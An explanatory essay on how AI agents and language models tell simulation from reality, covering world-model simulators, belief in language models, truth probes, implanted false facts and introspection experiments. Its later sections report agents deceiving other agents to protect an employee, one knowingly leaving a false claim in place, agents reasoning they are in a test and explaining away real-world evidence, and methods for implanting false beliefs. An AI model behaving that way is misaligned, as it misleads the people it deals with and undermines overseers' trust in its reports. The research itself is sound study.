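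Retraining also helps with a second problem, in which a model chooses as if its later choices will be as bad as those it learned from. In a card game that Douglas and colleagues describe, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a first heart wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. Those who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because they usually choose a heart later. Only a third of the winners started with a diamond, so a model that imitates winners does the same in a third of its games. But whenever it starts with a diamond, it plays two more and wins. Its own games include these wins, so if the designers repeatedly train it to imitate its winning games, the share it starts with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5.

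Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining removes self-delusion in the limit. They also found less self-delusion in small models after retraining them on simple games. They suggest that this is one reason training with human feedback makes language models more capable, but their experiments did not test that.

### Giving agents a simulator

Dreamer's designers decide when it runs a rollout and what happens to the result. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues left these decisions to the agents in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026). They tested nine models that work with images and text, from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. Four sets of tasks required actions such as crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a place in a house, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes onto targets in the puzzle game Sokoban. Another four were sets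 of questions about pictures.

At each step of an action task, an agent could either act immediately or first try the action in a simulator. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were right. The table shows each model's average success rate across the action tasks, and how often it used the simulator at least once when it had the option.

| Model | Success without simulator | Success with simulator available | Tasks where it used the simulator |
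|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | Nearly 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator available, and only the two GPT-5 models did better. Their average gains of one or two points could easily be due to chance, though GPT-5 improved from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake. When Qian and colleagues required agents to simulate before acting, success rates fell further. On the picture questions, a video generator provided the simulations. Most models hardly ever used it, and no model's average accuracy changed by more than a point.

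Real and simulated results went into the same running record, each tagged as real or simulated. Simulating an action left the real environment unchanged. Even so, agents got stuck in loops, kept making new plans without carrying them out, or misread what the simulator had shown them. Some misreadings may have involved mistaking a simulated move for a real one, but most of the problems Qian and colleagues describe concern how agents used predictions. Agents often used the simulator only to confirm their first guess, or ignored its results and became more confident in a wrong answer. Qian and colleagues sorted these failures with the help of GPT-4o, so their breakdown depends partly on that model's judgement.

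An agent can therefore fail even if it never confuses simulation with reality. A simulation is useful only if the agent draws the right conditional conclusion, for example that the ice would break if the agent went left, and then uses that conclusion to decide what to do. The tested models were often bad at this, but they all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may be better.

### Labels and gates

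Several proposals would have agents keep track of where their information came from. Ortega and colleagues say that engineers should treat a word as one symbol when an agent observes it and as an entirely different symbol when the agent produces it. This labels the word's origin, but it also increases the number of possible histories the agent has to learn how to respond to. If each of three events has two possible values, there are eight possible histories. If each event could also be either observed or self-produced, there are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, possible histories.

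Qian and colleagues suggest dividing the work between modules. One would decide whether to simulate or act, a second would compare results with expectations, and a third would store observations and release them when relevant. *Theoretical Foundations for Semantic Cognition in Artificial Intelligence* (Dumbrava, 2025) includes a gate that blocks external action during simulation. Such a gate would stop a robot from moving the cup while it was only simulating the move, but the robot would also need something to stop it from looking for the cup on the shelf afterwards.

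A label helps only if it changes how the agent treats information. The agents in Qian and colleagues' study had accurate labels and still handled simulated results badly. Dreamer's actor receives no labels, but the program never uses a rollout as an estimate of the present. Labels are more useful in an agent that keeps real and simulated results in one memory and must decide later how to use each.

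### Separation without a monitor

Some theories of consciousness, such as Lau's theory of reality monitoring, require a system to monitor its own perceptual states, which raises the question of whether an agent like Dreamer already does this. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed 14 indicators of consciousness that researchers could look for in AI systems. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), they took the indicators from several scientific theories and concluded that no AI system at the time was conscious, but that there were no obvious technical barriers to building one that had the indicators. In a 2025 update, they present the method more formally and argue that it can also cover theories on which the right computations are not enough for consciousness.

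One of the 2023 indicators is a monitor that distinguishes reliable perceptual representations from noise. *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) quotes a related indicator, which requires a general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions, and a strong disposition to update those beliefs in line with the monitor's output.

DreamerV3 keeps predicted states apart from its estimate of the present by running one procedure for playing and another for rollouts, so, unlike a brain, it never has to determine which it is doing. It has no monitor that checks whether a state came from the encoder or the dynamics predictor. If an engineer secretly passed a predicted state to the actor during a game, the actor would choose an action as usual, whereas a working monitor should at least sometimes detect the switch.

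Dreamer's training arguably compares predictions with observations, since it measures how far the dynamics predictor's output is from the encoder's, but this difference measures surprise rather than whether a signal came from outside. A real image of something unexpected would produce a large difference, and a predicted state would produce none if it replaced the encoder's output. A Bayesian filter comes closer to monitoring when it gives less weight to a noisy sensor, but it usually applies an estimate of how reliable the sensor is in general, without checking whether a particular signal came from outside.

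Engineers could add a monitor, much like the discriminator in Gershman's theory, by training another network to distinguish the encoder's states from the dynamics predictor's. The agent would then have something closer to the first indicator. It would have the second only if the monitor's outputs also changed both the agent's actions and its estimate of the world. Whether this would make consciousness more likely depends on whether the theories behind the indicators are right. Dreamer can plan without such a monitor because its program already determines how it uses each state.

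## Language models: belief, role play and taking a setting to be simulated

Unlike Dreamer, which has separate procedures for playing and simulating, a language model uses one procedure for everything it writes. It takes some text, calculates a probability for each possible next word, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and starts again. After "the cup fell off the", a good model gives "table" a high probability and "banana" a low one. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. They then train it further on people's ratings of its answers, which helps turn it into a chatbot.

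Language models are trained on text that includes accident reports, novels and plays. A model can therefore produce "the cup fell" as a report of what a kitchen camera recorded, as a line in a story, or as a lie told by a character who threw the cup. The sentence is the same in each case, so it isn't enough to show whether the model is committed to a cup having fallen, or to anything at all.

### Sentences in a memory file

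In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some AI systems, called language agents, have beliefs. A language agent is a program that adds a memory and a planning routine to a language model. The paper's main example is a group of agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent has a written backstory and a memory stream, a file in which the program records the agent's observations in ordinary English. The language model rates the importance of each memory, draws general conclusions and writes a plan for the day, and the program adds these to the file too. One agent's backstory gave it the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident, asked what they would like to do and worked their answers into its plans.

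With an invented memory about a café, the argument for belief goes like this:

1. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that thing, and everything else one believes, were true.
2. An agent with "the café is free on the 14th" in its memory stream is disposed to act in ways that would further its goals if the café were free on the 14th.
3. So the agent believes that the café is free on the 14th.

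The first premise is the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's account of belief. Interpretationists should accept the conclusion too, because a goal and some beliefs about the neighbours best explain the agent's many conversations. Schwitzgebel's account is more demanding. It counts conscious experiences among the typical signs of belief, so an agent without consciousness could be at most a borderline believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that if aliens visited Earth, people could know that the aliens had beliefs while still wondering whether they were conscious.

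A sentence in the file is not necessarily a belief, because the file also contains plans and desires. It could also contain "you imagined the café burning down". Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can say that this records a belief about what the agent imagined, not a belief that the café burned down. But the program would store "the café burned down" in the same way. The words "you imagined" work like a scope label, and the agent will avoid calling the fire brigade only if the language model takes them into account each time it reads the file.

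### Playing a part

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), proposed thinking of a chatbot as a character that a language model plays. Their case rests on how the model produces text:

1. A language model continues a text in ways that are typical of the texts it learned from.
2. In a conversation, the text so far implies a character, usually a helpful assistant, and the model supplies what that character would say next.
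3. If the text implied a character with the opposite opinions, the model would supply that character's words instead.
4. So what the character asserts does not show what the model believes.

They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot may claim to have thought of an object without having settled on one. If the user gives up, asks what the object was, and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers.

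An agent with a memory file could write "the object is a teapot" at the start of the game and consult the file before each answer. It would be committed to the teapot in a way that the bare model is not. The two arguments are therefore partly about different things. The same language model runs every agent in Smallville, and it may write one resident's plans assuming that the café is free and another's assuming that it is not. If anything in Smallville believes that the café is free, it is the agent, which consists of the model and one resident's file.

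Someone playing a part can still have beliefs, as Jim Carrey did when he played Andy Kaufman. The role-play argument shows that a model's words can differ from its beliefs, but not that it has none. Shanahan's 2022 claim that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences, could support that stronger conclusion. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, answer that this confuses what training rewards with how the model earns the reward. Evolution selected human beings for reproducing, and they came to track the truth about many things in the process.

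Keeping track of the truth may even help a model play a role. To write convincing dialogue for a man who lies about breaking a cup, it helps to keep track of both what he did and what he says he did. Researchers therefore need to find out whether something inside the model tracks the truth whichever character it is writing.

### Four conditions

An experimenter can find out what a person believes by offering her a bet, or by paying her according to the Brier score of her forecasts. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model can't receive the money and may not want it. On the other hand, researchers can read every number inside the model, change any of them and start the same conversation again. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking for an internal representation of truth, meaning some way in which the model marks a sentence as true or false and then uses the mark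 in deciding what to write. They propose four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: on subjects where the model should know the answers, the representation should mostly mark true sentences as true and false ones as false.
- Coherence: it should respect logic and meaning. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should do the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup".
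- Uniformity: it should work in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers, so that researchers can read it on subjects where they don't know the answers.
- Use: the model should rely on it, in the way appropriate to belief, when producing text.

Herrmann and Levinstein give an example of how to test whether a model uses a representation. A model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella instead of a newspaper. Researchers then alter the model's internal activity so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was relying on that representation.

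Coherence cannot separate belief from imagining, because a well-made story is coherent too. Herrmann and Levinstein note that "true at world *w*", for some merely possible world *w*, would satisfy the coherence condition as well as "true" does. Accuracy rules out most stories, but researchers can check it only on settled facts. For those facts, being true coincides with other properties, such as being believed by most Westerners. A model that tracked what a well-informed author would write might therefore pass the accuracy test.

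That leaves use, which also separated the woman's belief that the cup was broken from her daydream. But models also use fictional facts. If a story puts the cup on the ceiling, the model has to use that information to write the next sentence. Only the qualification "in the way appropriate to belief" excludes such cases, and Herrmann and Levinstein admit that nobody yet understands a model's workings well enough to test for this across many tasks. One sign of belief would be that the model keeps using the information outside the story, for example when someone asks it for advice about a real cup.

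### How a probe works

To find a representation of truth, researchers use a probe, a small separate program that takes the model's internal activity as input. A language model turns each word into a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, and passes it through a series of layers that adjust it. Along the way, the last word's vector collects the information that the model needs to predict what comes next. Building a truth probe takes four steps:

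1. Collect statements that are known to be true or false.
2. Run each one through the model and record the last word's vector at a chosen layer.
3. Find a weight for each number in the vector, so that the weighted sum tends to be positive for true statements and negative for false ones.
4. Apply the same weights to statements that played no part in step 3.

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, and the weights were 1 and −1. A statement with the vector (3, 1) gets a score of 3 − 1 = 2. A common formula, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*)), turns a score *s* into a probability, here 0.88. A statement with the vector (1, 3) scores −2 and gets 0.12. The probe receives only the vector, not the sentence. Its 0.88 means that the vector resembles those of true statements, which may not be how confident the model is that the statement is true.

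Probes can also track something other than truth. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained accurate probes on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that none of these statements contained "not". When they added negated versions, accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark later found that the direction separating true from false could differ between positive and negative statements about cities, which counts against uniformity.

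Fiction also makes probe results harder to interpret. Suppose a model is continuing a novel in which Paris is the capital of Italy, and a researcher applies a probe to that claim. The probe might track what is true in the world, what is true in the novel, or what the speaking character believes. These mostly agree in ordinary factual text, so a probe trained on such text could be tracking any of them.

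In a study that Herrmann and Levinstein cite, James Campbell, Richard Ren and Phillip Guo told a Llama model to answer true-or-false questions dishonestly. They could make it answer honestly under the same instruction by altering 46 of its attention heads, components that move information between words. This suggests that the model still had the right answers available while it played a liar.

### False facts, implanted

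Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to give models false beliefs and then measured how deep the beliefs went. They used 24 claims, from false but conceivable news items to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and did most of their tests on the model Llama 3.3 70B. They compared three methods:

- Prompting: they wrote 20 system prompts, which are instructions that come before a conversation, and used the most convincing.
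- Editing: they altered selected weights inside the model to replace one fact with another.
- Training on documents: they had a model write news articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the claim for granted, and trained Llama on 40,000 of them mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

One false claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F. To test generality, Slocum and colleagues gave the model tasks that depended on the claim but didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven, drafting safety rules for a bakery and estimating a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. To test robustness, they told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from what it actually believed. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage that repeated the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four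 turns.

Editing failed both kinds of test. The other two methods differed mainly in robustness:

| Test | Convincing prompt | Training on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the claim in related tasks | Usually, but not the most absurd claims | Usually, but not the most absurd claims |
| Keeps the claim when challenged | Often gives it up | Usually keeps it, except for some of the least plausible claims |
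| Ordinary truth probe classes the claim as true | Usually, but not the most absurd claims | Usually, but not the most absurd claims |
| Stricter probe detects that the claim is false | Yes | Yes, except for the most plausible claims |

Like the lawyer whose client is probably guilty, the prompted model worked from the claim across a range of tasks but often dropped it when asked what it really believed. Yet the ordinary probe classed the claim as true and the real fact as false. Like a novel, the system prompt is a text according to which something false is true. So the probe seems to detect something closer to "true according to the text so far" than to what the model would stand by when questioned.

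For the stricter probe, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probes missed all the false claims about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. The model seems to have represented the missed claims much as it represented real facts. It had no contrary information about the later events, and it found many of the claims about them plausible even before they were implanted.

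The claims the stricter probe did detect are harder to interpret. One component of the probe also responded to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may have represented some implanted claims partly as suppositions. But another component responded to how normal a text was, and the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have been detecting the documents' style. Slocum and colleagues say that the model does not necessarily disbelieve a claim that a probe can detect.

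Robustness is also an imperfect test of belief. People give up beliefs when they hear a good argument, and a patient with Capgras delusion may keep his belief no matter what anyone says. Generality is a better test, because beliefs have wide scope, but some of the results are mixed. The model that learned the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a passage stating the law, it correctly identified the law as false. Schwitzgebel would probably call this in-between believing.

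*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests a method that combines prompting with training. It puts each false fact in a tagged block of the system prompt and trains the model on 200 to 500 documents written as if the fact were true, presumably so that the model learns to treat anything in the block as true. This works better than prompting alone, but over several turns of argument the model abandons the false facts more easily than models that each learned a single fact from 10,000 documents.

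### Noticing an inserted concept

Researchers can read a model's internal states with a probe, and they have also tested whether the model can report those states itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested this by inserting concepts into a model's activity. To get a vector for a concept such as dust, he recorded the model's activity just before it replied to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the vector to its activity and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

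A trial counted as a success only if the model reported a thought before naming the concept, so that it could not base the report on seeing the concept in its own output. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded on about 20% of trials when the concept was injected at the best layer and strength. It never reported detecting a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was "no".

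The model sometimes failed to recognize the injected concept as a thought. When Lindsey injected "ocean", it denied detecting any thought and added that the ocean remained calm. When he injected "dust" very strongly, it reported a faint speck of dust, as though the concept were something in front of it. When he asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

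In another test, he injected a concept into the model while it read an unrelated sentence. All the models he tried did better than chance at both copying out the sentence and naming the concept. Doing both is a simple form of telling a thought from an input.

Lindsey also tested whether models could recognise their own outputs. He inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, and in its next reply the model called the word an accident. But if he also injected the vector for "bread" into the model's activity before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intended. It seems to have compared the word with its own earlier activity, similar to how the brain compares a sensation with the one it predicted. This comparison can fail in the same way as a person's memory of whether she did something or only imagined it, because both rely on traces that someone else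 can plant.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) looks for the source of this ability in models whose internal workings outside researchers can study. It mainly tests three versions of Gemma 3 27B: one trained only to predict text, one trained further to be an assistant, and one with a pattern of activity linked to refusing requests removed. The last two columns below are calculated assuming an injection on half of the trials.

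| Version | Says "yes" with injection | Says "yes" without | Chance that a "yes" is right | Chance that a "no" is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | About 40% | 42.3% | 49% | 49% |
| Assistant | 10.8% | 0% | 100% | 53% |
| Assistant, refusal removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 90% | 72% |

The text predictor's answers are uninformative. The assistant's "yes" is reliable, but its "no" is right only slightly more often than chance. Removing the refusal pattern makes "no" more informative but causes some false alarms. This suggests that training had taught the assistant to deny having thoughts even when it could detect the injection. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability to detect injections was still absent after training to imitate good answers and first appeared when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

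The results also depend on the role the model is playing. Gemma did best in its usual role of assistant. When prompted to write a scene in which an AI reports on its internal state, it made up detections, as a novelist would, because the story is better if the character notices something.

Detecting an injected concept is a kind of reality monitoring and, like reality monitoring in people, does not establish what the system believes. A concept such as "bread" is not a claim, so a model cannot believe it. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the model answers "no" by default when asked whether a concept has been injected, and certain components block this answer when they detect a disturbance in its activity. Writing a story causes no such disturbance, so a model could be good at detecting injections and still have no way of detecting that it is writing fiction.

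### Believing that the setting is simulated

A woman who pictures an earthquake is simulating one. If she feels the floor shake in a science museum and thinks "this is the earthquake simulator", she has a belief about where she is and isn't simulating anything. That belief would be dangerous if the earthquake were real. Similarly, an artificial agent may conclude that it is being tested without simulating anything itself.

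Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Trilemma*, studied agents whose setting really was simulated. Each agent acted for one employee of an invented company and helped to divide up work. Two employees, Alice and Carol, had each told friends in private that they would not work with Bob, who had harassed them, but one of them had to work with him. Their agents had instructions not to reveal anything private, while other agents pressed them for reasons. Of the 135 agents that tried to keep their employee away from Bob, 41 made false claims and another 66 misled the other agents with true ones.

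These models write out their reasoning before they act, and in that reasoning 20 of the 41 acknowledged that the claim was false before making it. In a related run, Alice's agent told the group that she had never done a particular kind of software release, although she had done two. It then noted its mistake and considered correcting it, but left the claim in place because it helped Alice, and later told her privately that it was untrue. Even if models only play roles, and this one was playing an assistant with a guilty conscience, it had to keep the truth separate from what it had announced.

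Taraz and colleagues used language models as judges to find out which agents suspected that their setting was artificial. Writing "Dan's agent" or describing itself as responding to events isn't evidence that an agent is suspicious, because both are accurate descriptions of its situation within the setting. The judges picked out 3,768 sentences that might show suspicion, but agents treated the world as constructed in only 38% of them. Of 350 agents, 90 treated the situation, the people or the data as made up, and 71 of those ran on two DeepSeek models. Another 38 noticed only that the environment was simulated, mostly because its clock moved forward each time they used a tool. The remaining 222 expressed neither thought.

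The 90 agents were right, since the company did not exist. Whether they believed it depends partly on how the thought affected their actions. Among the agents acting for Alice and Carol, 34 of the 41 that suspected a test deceived the others (83%), compared with 66 of the 89 that expressed no suspicion (74%). Most of this gap arose because the DeepSeek models deceived often whether or not they suspected anything. Taraz and colleagues conclude that suspicion had no large effect on deception, though a modest one is possible.

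This could mean that the suspicion was an idle thought that didn't affect behavior. But someone who believes she is in a test may have conflicting reasons. She may feel free to deceive people who don't exist, because she can't hurt them, but she may also want to behave as the testers would like. One agent reasoned that in the test it was probably meant not to reveal the reason about Bob. That agent used the thought to decide what to do, which is some evidence of belief, although an agent that took the company to be real would have had other reasons to keep the secret.

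Taraz and colleagues also mention a 2026 incident report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The report describes agents that repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation and explained away evidence that they were acting on the real internet. Their actions affected real people, and if they believed they were in a simulation, they were wrong.
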